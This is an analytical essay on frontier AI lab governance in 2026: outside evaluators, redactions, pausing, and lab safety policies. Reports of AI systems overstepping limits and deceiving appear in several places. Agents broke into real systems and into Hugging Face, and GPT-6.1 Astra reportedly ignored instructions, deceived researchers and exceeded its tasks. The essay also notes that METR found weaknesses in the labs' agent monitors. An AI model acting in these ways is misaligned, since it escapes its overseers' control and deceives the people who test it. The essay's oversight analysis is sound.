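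According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day. METR had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims.

### Problems that the companies had missed

In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's equivalent, with a similar result, according to METR's *Updates*. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but that METR has not verified this.

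While preparing to show its records to outsiders, Anthropic also found an incident it had missed. In July it had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling material for METR in August came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

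These cases are strong evidence against the assumption that insiders already know what outsiders would find. Anthropic and OpenAI had the data, the models and far more people, but still overlooked important things.

### Who decided what the public could read?

METR's agreements with companies have given it very different rights to publish.

| Assessment | What the company controlled | What readers didn't get |
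|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI set the dates and could redact non-public information | Context on how the main model was trained, and all but thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it entirely | Nothing, because Anthropic made no redactions |
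| Acceleration assessment at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The October review had the worst formal terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of that report. They made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but altered none of their conclusions. Still, a veto is bad for readers even when the company doesn't use it. If Anthropic had suppressed a hostile review, the public might never have learned that it existed, so the published reviews may be more favorable than the full set.

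Redactions do less harm when evaluators can tell readers about them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions apart from what METR noted in the text. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. But METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

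During the Hugging Face investigation, METR's staff worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They wrote that this worry affected some judgement calls in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. METR's wording is probably, if anything, milder than it would be if METR didn't need to be invited back.

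### How embedded evaluators work

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a company with access to its internal models and data. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier lab give these evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and said Anthropic would adopt the arrangement regardless of what other companies did.

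On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun working with a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic reports in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. It says evaluators should have expertise in frontier models and own no shares in the company they assess.

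OpenAI has also promised to let outside safety monitors in. The companies that signed the White House accord in September made a looser pledge, to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which they might satisfy by emailing documents to an auditor.

Gyges (2026) flatly rejected Amodei's proposal in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab employees. It refuses cash from the labs but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Anthropic can also throw METR out, which a bank can't do to its regulator.

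METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free model access in its six days at OpenAI. One member of the team assessing Anthropic had turned down a job offer there, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Joe Benton moved from Anthropic to METR, another sign of how small the field is.

But Gyges was writing in September. In November METR said publicly that Anthropic had plausibly passed a warning threshold that the company said it had not reached. METR also said that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. An organisation that existed to flatter Anthropic probably would not have done this. His objection about power holds up much better, because METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, a risk that bank supervisors do not face.

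Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of measuring whether people might lose control of AI is still too young for anyone to "verify" or "audit" much. Accountants can report that a company's books are in order without publishing every receipt because they broadly agree on what that means, but AI evaluators have no such agreement. METR's team members did not all agree on how fast Anthropic was accelerating, even though they had the same evidence, so a reader who gets only the verdict is missing a good deal.

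### Outside testers without an invitation

Most people who test AI models do so without any company's permission. Terms of service often forbid users to get around a model's safeguards, which testers have to attempt. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) warned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that researchers who did this in good faith risked losing their accounts or being sued. They asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend these researchers if they followed rules for disclosing what they found. They argued that programmes giving selected researchers special access were no substitute, because the company chooses who takes part.

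A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that receive the reports and legally protect the people who file them, and a way to share reports with other developers, since a trick that works against one model often works against several.

The European Union has since taken up part of the idea. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test for the gravest risks. The evaluators must meet certain conditions, such as respecting users' data and following the company's disclosure procedure. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the chapter, but Meta refused.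 In 2024 the US Copyright Office turned down a request to exempt this kind of research from the ban on breaking digital locks.

The European terms on publication are better than those METR accepted at Anthropic. But a promise not to sue doesn't give testers access to an unreleased model or the private version of a risk report. It protects people who study a company's products, but most of the disputed questions are about the company itself.

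### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. By 2 October 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had reported that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and that some of the information allegedly shared might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

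A week later, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what the researchers had shared.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him over the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three fired employees said Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed the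 company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would make colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the answer depends on messages that neither side has published. A company can't let outsiders in without enforcing confidentiality, and being assigned to work with an evaluator doesn't entitle an employee to share everything. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, if employees don't know what they may share, they are safest telling evaluators as little as possible. A written rule about what employees may tell an embedded evaluator, with a promise not to punish anyone who follows it, would protect the company's secrets and make the evaluator more useful.

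### What is left of the access objection

The insiders' premise has held up well. METR learned things at Anthropic and OpenAI that it could not have learned by reading or testing from outside, and some capable outsiders who lacked that information had misjudged the pace of progress. Critics who make confident claims about unreleased models should take this seriously.

Seeing more did not generally make METR more favourable to the companies, contrary to the conclusion insiders draw. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its July models was low, but disagreed with how the company had described its acceleration, and found weaknesses in monitoring that two labs had missed. Insiders can still say that the full picture looks different from inside, but critics can now reply that METR has seen a good part of it and became more worried about the speed of progress.

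The lack of access is now mostly a problem for readers of METR's reports, who must take METR's word for the evidence that Anthropic removed. METR's word deserves more weight than Anthropic's because METR doesn't sell the models. Mowshowitz accepts that some redactions were necessary, but he supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the removed evidence. Legislators could then examine it without relying on METR's judgement or needing Anthropic's permission.

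## Do critics demand what no single company can do?

METR was more worried about the speed of AI progress after its time at Anthropic. A critic who shares that worry will naturally ask the company to slow down. Insiders reply that if Anthropic stopped tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers would carry on.

Dario Amodei made this case in an October 2026 reply to the AI policy campaigner Nathan Calvin, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a careful company sets an example that its rivals copy. He thinks this works far better when the careful company is at the frontier. In his view, a company that stopped would give up its influence and get little in return.

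This argument holds only if rivals carry on much as before, influence belongs to whoever is at the frontier, and the company uses that influence for safety. Amodei himself softens the second condition in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by continuing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all stopped. The comparison explains why a company won't stop, but it doesn't show that stopping would hurt anyone else. To show that, insiders must also argue that the world is in more danger when a careful lab drops out.

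Critics who want restraint may also be asking for quite different things:

- A unilateral pause: the company stops building while its competitors continue.
- A binding conditional commitment: the company promises now to stop if certain things happen, in a form that it can't easily undo.
- Support for a coordinated slowdown: the company presses governments and rivals for common limits that outsiders can check.
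- Disclosure: the company tells outsiders how fast its models are improving and what has gone wrong.

Only the first of these requires a company to fall behind on its own.

### A toy model of one lab stopping

Suppose one of several frontier labs is more careful than the rest. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if every lab races and 8% if they all slow down under rules that outsiders can check.

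If the careful lab stops alone, the others have one less competitor and may take more time over safety, but less careful companies are then in the lead. Suppose the risk is 20% if the lab carries on. If the reduced competition takes 3 points off and the less careful leadership adds 2, the total is 19% and the lab should stop. If the reduced competition takes off only 1 point and the less careful leadership adds 3, the total is 22% and the lab should carry on. The decision depends on whether losing a competitor would slow the others enough to make up for leaving less careful companies in the lead.

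That settles the matter only if stopping has no effect on the chance of a coordinated slowdown, and it probably would have some. A lab that stopped might raise that chance by shocking governments into acting, or lower it by losing the money, newest models and political access that let it argue for a slowdown. Since a slowdown is worth 12 points and one lab's stopping is worth 1 or 2, even a modest change in that chance can outweigh the direct benefit of stopping.

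Suppose the chance of a verified slowdown is *q* if the lab carries on and *p* if it stops. The risk from carrying on is then 20 − 12*q* per cent. The risk from stopping is 19 − 11*p* per cent if the other labs ease off, or 22 − 14*p* per cent if they don't. Setting either of these equal to the risk from carrying on gives the value of *p* above which stopping is safer.

| Chance of a slowdown if the lab carries on | Chance needed if the other labs ease off (19%) | Chance needed if less careful labs take over (22%) |
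|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 23% |
| 20% | 13% | 31% |
| 30% | 24% | 40% |

In the gloomy case, stopping is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a slowdown by at least 10 percentage points. In the hopeful case, stopping is worthwhile even if the lab loses some of its power to bring about a slowdown, but not if it loses too much. An insider who thinks Anthropic's position makes a slowdown much more likely can therefore accept the critics' 19% and still refuse to stop. But that insider has to believe that Anthropic is using its position to bring about a slowdown.

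There is little evidence on how rivals would react if the leading company stopped. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which suggests that the others would slow down somewhat. Karpf (2026), an outside critic replying to Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged in September that Anthropic was winning the race. But Amodei also says that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the runner-up would soon reach the point where the leader had stopped.

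Even some hostile accounts of Anthropic partly support the 22% case. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic's models are less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways, and that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. But rivals might keep the practices they have already copied.

None of this is precise enough to distinguish a 19 from a 22. Anyone who is sure that a unilateral pause would help, or that it would make things worse, is claiming to know how OpenAI and Google would respond to something that has never happened.

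Some critics favor a pause because they think it would make a slowdown more likely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the pause is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. In the toy model, this is a bet that *p* is large. The bet is more plausible for the United States than for one company, because a company cannot offer a treaty.

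### When labs have held back

On 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz also reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if needed.

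Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for companies this close together. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he adds that US labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland's group used its own model of AI progress to estimate that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

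Both could be right. The six weeks may use up much of Anthropic's lead and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives, because the company's research continued in the meantime. That is roughly what the insiders' objection predicts: one lab loses much of its lead and the world gains little time. But the forecast leaves out the reason for the delay. If Anthropic's weights are harder to steal in January than they were in November, that is worth having even if the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only three days.

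Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into better models. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect. In his group's model, applying the wait throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants legislators to impose delays the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a critic who wants one company to slow down should ask for a longer waiting period rather than a later training run.

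OpenAI's best-known act of restraint was its decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It confirmed the decision on 28 September, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

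OpenAI made a real sacrifice by giving up a finished product that it expected to be a major improvement. But a model that ignores instructions is also a bad product, and customers still had something new to buy because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month. Cancelling a launch is also different from pausing development.

US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in summer 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By September, Karpf thought the company was ahead. A few weeks without its best products evidently didn't ruin it, although its researchers could keep working during the suspension.

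Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until 2026 and led a research infrastructure team there, gives a less flattering picture. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he says he was gradually disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked falling behind. By his account, Anthropic at first doubted whether it should improve capabilities at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier as desirable. He published the letter four days before Amodei disclosed the delay, so Anthropic has taken that risk at least once since he left.

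These cases count against the claim that no company can slow down alone. Labs can delay a training run or cancel a launch, and have survived doing so. But none of these cases involved a halt lasting a year or more, and the insiders' argument is still strong for halts that long.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3 of its scaling policy

A company that won't stop today can promise to stop later in circumstances it specifies in advance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) began as a promise that made meeting safety standards a condition for building more capable models.

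In Calvin's words, version 3 of Anthropic's policy, adopted in 2026, "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about the risk. Anthropic now promises to publish more about the dangers of its models and to have outsiders review its assessments, both of which it can do alone. It also promises to recommend precautions that the whole industry would need to take to keep the risk low.

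Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The reasoning behind it is a form of the same objection, since the old promise could have required Anthropic to stop while less careful rivals continued. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as writing that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped.

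Some defenders of the change go further and call it an honest admission. They argue that if Anthropic was never going to stop alone, a policy that said otherwise misled the public, and that detailed risk reports at least give legislators something to act on.

Critics have answered in several ways. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, had a low opinion of the original policy. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she faults it for focusing on future catastrophes instead of the harm current chatbots do, and says the company is now dropping a "veneer of safety". Others object that publishing reports and inviting reviewers never forces a company to act against its own interests. If METR told Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to release, Anthropic could still release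 it.

The critics' best reply is that a company can promise to stop on condition that its rivals stop too. A company that promises to stop if it can't show that its model is safe may end up stopping alone. That can't happen under a promise such as "We will stop if OpenAI and Google also stop, and METR confirms it." The objection is a reasonable defence for abandoning the first kind of promise, but not a reason to avoid making the second. Anthropic has described the conditions under which a pause would be worthwhile, but that is not a commitment to join one when they are met.

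A company may also have reason to break its promise. In the toy model's pessimistic case, a lab that reaches its own red line faces a 22% risk if it keeps its promise and 20% if it breaks it. Because breaking the promise lowers the risk, the lab will be tempted to do so with a clear conscience. Rivals and governments can foresee this, so the promise won't influence them beforehand, which was much of the reason for making it.

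The remedy is to let somebody outside the company penalize it for breaking the promise. In an online discussion of *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic's own institute, one reader proposed that anyone who gave the company $100 billion within a week should get standing to sue if it breached or changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in the next five years. The price was presumably a joke, but the mechanism is sound, and a company can sign a contract like that without waiting for its competitors.

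OpenAI still promises to stop development if it reaches a level of risk that its safety policy defines as "critical", and to resume only with stronger controls. Nolan reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, several outside experts thought the episode might have reached that level. OpenAI shut down the unreleased research model involved but did not confirm whether the episode was critical. A pledge to pause is much weaker when the company that made it also decides whether it applies. METR's dispute with Anthropic over "not yet" and "plausibly already" was about the same weakness.

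### What the Pacing the Frontier signatories asked for

A company can argue for a coordinated slowdown without slowing down itself, so the objection that it can't act alone doesn't apply to this demand. Many insiders agree, and said so in the public statement Pacing the Frontier on 28 July 2026.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the letter, whose signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They said that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build better AI.

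A software developer copied the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The copy has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous.

| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Google and Meta are much bigger than Anthropic, so the difference in support among their staff is larger than it looks from these numbers. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Joe Carlsmith, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned six weeks later.

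None of the signatories promised anything, whether to slow their own work, to stop at a particular level of danger, or to resign if their employer opposed the tools they were asking for. They asked for a way to slow down that somebody might use later, not for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

Seventy of them left comments, which show how much disagreement the wording allows. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban might soon be urgent. Dylan Moore, also at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing while competitors advanced. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does,"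 which is the simplest statement of the insiders' objection.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed too, and said he'd also like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. One lab can begin that work alone, for example by building ways for outsiders to check how much computing power it uses for automated research.

In September, Amodei (2026) asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying outright that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Now he thinks an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with evaluators inside each company, a step Anthropic took on its own. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety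 standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The second step has a legal obstacle. Benton points out that companies would currently risk antitrust liability if they agreed to restrain themselves together, because agreements between rivals to produce less are suspect under competition law. Amodei likewise says that some kinds of coordination will need government support. So it would be unfair to blame the labs for not agreeing to slow down, though it is fair to ask whether they are lobbying for a law that would allow it.

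China is the harder obstacle. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. If Amodei's estimate of the US lead is right, American companies could together slow down by some months without losing it. That would be enough if safety takes months, but Lifland thinks it takes many years, and concludes that the risk can't become very small without a deal that includes China. In the toy model, Amodei and Lifland disagree about which countries have to take part before the risk falls to 8%.

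A slowdown could suit Anthropic, the leading company, by preserving its lead. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but asks whether an industry should be allowed to police itself. Anthropic's possible gain is a good reason for governments rather than companies to set the pace. It also means that Anthropic would give up less by supporting a coordinated slowdown than by accepting most other forms of restraint, which makes half-hearted support harder to excuse.

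### Nathan Calvin's nine complaints

In his October criticism of Anthropic, Calvin listed nine things the company had done in about a year and tried to work out from them what kind of company it is. Amodei's answers, as Mowshowitz summarises them, fall into three groups.

| Calvin's complaint | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Set up a team to design its own chips | Ordinary business |
| 2. Made deals for $500 billion of computing power | Ordinary business |
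| 3. Has Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business |
| 4. Spends heavily on computing to speed up AI research | Ordinary business |
| 5. Dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop from the RSP | Defended as necessary flexibility |
| 6. Wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework", with nothing binding on models used inside the company | Defended as necessary flexibility |
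| 7. Told Congress that Claude's break-ins to outside systems came from a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked this back | Could have been handled better |
| 8. Commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House accord | Could have been handled better |
| 9. Gave Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law | Could have been handled better |

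Amodei added that the first four items came before the call to pace the frontier. They follow from the strategy, because a company that has to be at the frontier needs chips and will use its models to build better models. Anyone who accepts the race to the top should accept these items, which will alarm those who reject it. But Anthropic's chief executive has been saying since September that the industry must slow down, so timing can't justify what the company spends on faster AI research after that, and it needs a different defence. A reader named RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, noted one change in November: Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

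The eighth item matters more than most careless remarks because, if safety were impossible from second place, almost any compromise to stay ahead would be justified. In a later footnote, Amodei leaves room for restraint by making a much weaker claim, that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading.

The ninth is about what Anthropic asks for when it can write the rules. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, explained that Anthropic's draft bill turned proposals the company had made for months into legislative language for a few congressional offices. He said some ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay, were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to put them into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that people take a circulated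 bill as a statement of what a company wants. He thought the draft was not clearly better than no bill, given how much state law it would displace.

Cimino's explanation is believable, and it means that in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was giving Congress less than its chief executive was asking for in public. By the end of November, Amodei was proposing a federal law that would limit the speed of AI-driven research and let states set stricter rules in most areas. It isn't known whether the criticism changed his mind, but his new position is much closer to what the critics wanted.

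### Do good acts make up for broken commitments?

Amodei answered Calvin's list with one of his own. Over the same year, he wrote, Anthropic did many things that helped safety and hurt its business:

- It supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was politically unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.
- It put very strict biological safeguards on its models.
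- It delayed the release of its Mythos model.
- It published a policy essay calling for regulation.
- It clashed with the US Department of War.
- It supported export controls on chips.
- It refused to sell to companies based in China.
- It published long risk reports and system cards.
- It contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Amodei believes these far outweigh Calvin's items. As for the mistakes, Mowshowitz reads him as thinking that the right number isn't zero, because a company that never did anything it later regretted would be moving too cautiously or saying too little.

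Mowshowitz accepts that the acts on Amodei's list were costly. He adds that in several cases other considerations, some of them not public, had forced Anthropic to act. A few of the acts also hurt Anthropic's competitors. Export controls hold back Chinese labs, for example, so support for them is weak evidence of self-sacrifice even if the policy is right.

Whether the good acts make up for the bad ones depends on the question. Amodei's method of adding up the good and the bad is appropriate for judging whether the world is better off with Anthropic. In that total, strict safeguards against bioweapons might well count for more than a clumsy letter to Congress.

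That argument doesn't work for someone deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's next promise. A firm that donates a twentieth of its stock is generous, but if it also rewrites its safety policy when the policy becomes inconvenient, it hasn't shown that it will stop when it says it will. Almost everything on Amodei's list was voluntary, and the company could choose when to act and how much to give up. Items 5, 6 and 9 on Calvin's list concern rules that would bind Anthropic even when it didn't want to be bound.

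The most relevant good acts are therefore those in which Anthropic gave up some of its position in the race, rather than revenue. Examples are the Mythos delay and the six-week training delay, which came after the exchange with Calvin. Both are evidence that the company will sometimes accept a weaker position for the sake of safety, but they are far smaller than the commitment it withdrew.

The argument that some error is acceptable is right, but honest mistakes should fall on both sides. The three that Amodei conceded all made Anthropic look better or gave it more freedom. This is less suspicious than it seems, because Calvin was compiling a list of complaints and was unlikely to include cases in which the company was too hard on itself. A fair test would take all of Anthropic's public statements on a subject and count the errors in each direction. METR's reviews of the risk reports come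 closest so far. The clearest discrepancy METR found, over how much AI was speeding up research, also made the company's position sound more comfortable than it was.

### Changing the conditions that make it impossible to stop

Nate Soares, a longtime critic of the race to superintelligence, says in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that he has no confident answer to whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because you think you can do it more safely than the competition. But he argues that a company that takes on this responsibility also takes on a greater one, to do everything in its power to "*change the circumstances*". His argument doesn't depend on whether the toy model is right.

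On his argument, if Anthropic races only because it can't stop the others, then it is in a terrible position by its own account and should be trying harder than anyone to get out of it. The toy model supports this, since a verified slowdown lowers the risk by 12 points, while the choice that insiders and critics argue about most changes it by 1 or 2.

Soares thinks Anthropic fails this test partly because of how its leaders talk. In September the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation and insisted that it was not mainly a complaint about Anthropic, a claim Coxon denied almost immediately. Amodei came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A company can speak plainly on television without an agreement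 with OpenAI and without revealing trade secrets, and if it needs the public to support a slowdown, it should tell the public why.

In Amodei's defence, he had by then signed Pacing the Frontier and published an essay saying that AI must slow down, and eleven days after Soares's article he outlined a law to slow it. Few chief executives have asked for so much regulation of their own product. He also disagrees that the circumstances are as terrible as Soares believes. In his November essay he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will do a great deal of good, and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever ceased to believe AI could be built safely.

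In that remark, Amodei promises a unilateral pause, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a company that stops alone achieves nothing. He states no threshold for pausing, and he would apparently judge for himself when to do it. Critics could reasonably ask him to write down what evidence would change his mind, and to let METR decide when that evidence has appeared.

"Everything in your power" is also too demanding to be much use as a standard, since there is always another interview to give or another senator to call. Benton's list is easier to check. He wants the public to demand that AI companies

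- disclose more about how fast their models are improving and how close they are to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves;
- report safety incidents and near misses under stricter requirements;
- write safety frameworks that meet minimum standards of adequacy;
- submit to independent assessments of whether they meet those standards.

A single company can do nearly all of this even if its rivals do nothing. Anthropic has started on the fourth by giving METR access. On the second, Axios reported in September that OpenAI was still working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. No competitor was stopping it from adopting one. The third needs someone else to decide what counts as adequate, but a company can publish its framework and invite METR to say where it falls short.

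The first puts a company at the greatest disadvantage, because figures on the pace of research may help competitors. Anthropic gave that reason for redacting most of METR's best evidence. But a company can report how much faster its research is moving without explaining how it sped up. The public learned a great deal from METR's published estimate of Anthropic's pace, which didn't show OpenAI how to match it.

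Benton doubts that governments will find the will to restrain AI while only the companies can see the frontier. If he is right, a lab that says it is waiting for a coordinated slowdown can help bring one about by publishing what it knows about how fast its own AI development is moving.

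## If a careful researcher leaves, does a less careful one take the job?

Anthropic keeps developing frontier AI partly because its rivals would carry on without it. Many lab employees make a similar argument about their own jobs. The safety researchers Benton knows fear that if they stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place", and that if they carry on, they may share in enormous harm.

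The first half of this dilemma is about replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same job if one person turned it down. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, did much to popularise the idea and later apologised for how it had presented the argument. Its 2015 article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had turned the job down, another surgeon would probably have taken it, so her choice saved fewer than 100 lives.

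### What a person's choice changes

Score the effect of a post at zero if it stays empty. Let *v* be the effect of your own work in it, *w* the effect of the replacement's work, and *r* the probability that someone else fills the post if you don't. If you take the job, the world gets *v*. If you turn it down, the world gets *w* with probability *r* and otherwise nothing, which averages out at *r*·*w*. So the difference you make by taking the job is

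impact = *v* − *r*·*w*.

As a made-up example, suppose a careful researcher would do 10 units of good in a safety post, the next candidate would do 6, and the lab has an 80% chance of filling the post without her. Her expected impact is 10 − 0.8 × 6 = 5.2 units, because nearly half the good she does would, on average, have happened anyway.

Now suppose the post is in capabilities research, which makes models more powerful, and the work is harmful. The careful researcher does 10 units of harm and her less careful replacement would do 12. If the lab has a 90% chance of filling the post without her, her impact is −10 − 0.9 × (−12) = +0.8. She does harm, but the world is slightly better off because she took the job. If the chance is only 70%, her impact is −1.6 and she should refuse. She breaks even when *r*, the chance that the lab fills the post without her, is 10/12, or about 0.83.

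A high *r* strengthens the capabilities researcher's case but weakens the safety researcher's. Her impact is 4 if she is certain to be replaced and 10 if nobody would replace her. So safety staff who argue that someone else would take their jobs are making their own work sound less important. A better argument is that the replacement would do the job less well, and that leaving it unfilled would be worse still. A high *r* helps the safety researcher's case only if the replacement would do harm, for instance by approving dangerous models. If *w* is −3, her impact rises to 12.4. Benton's colleagues may have something like this in mind.

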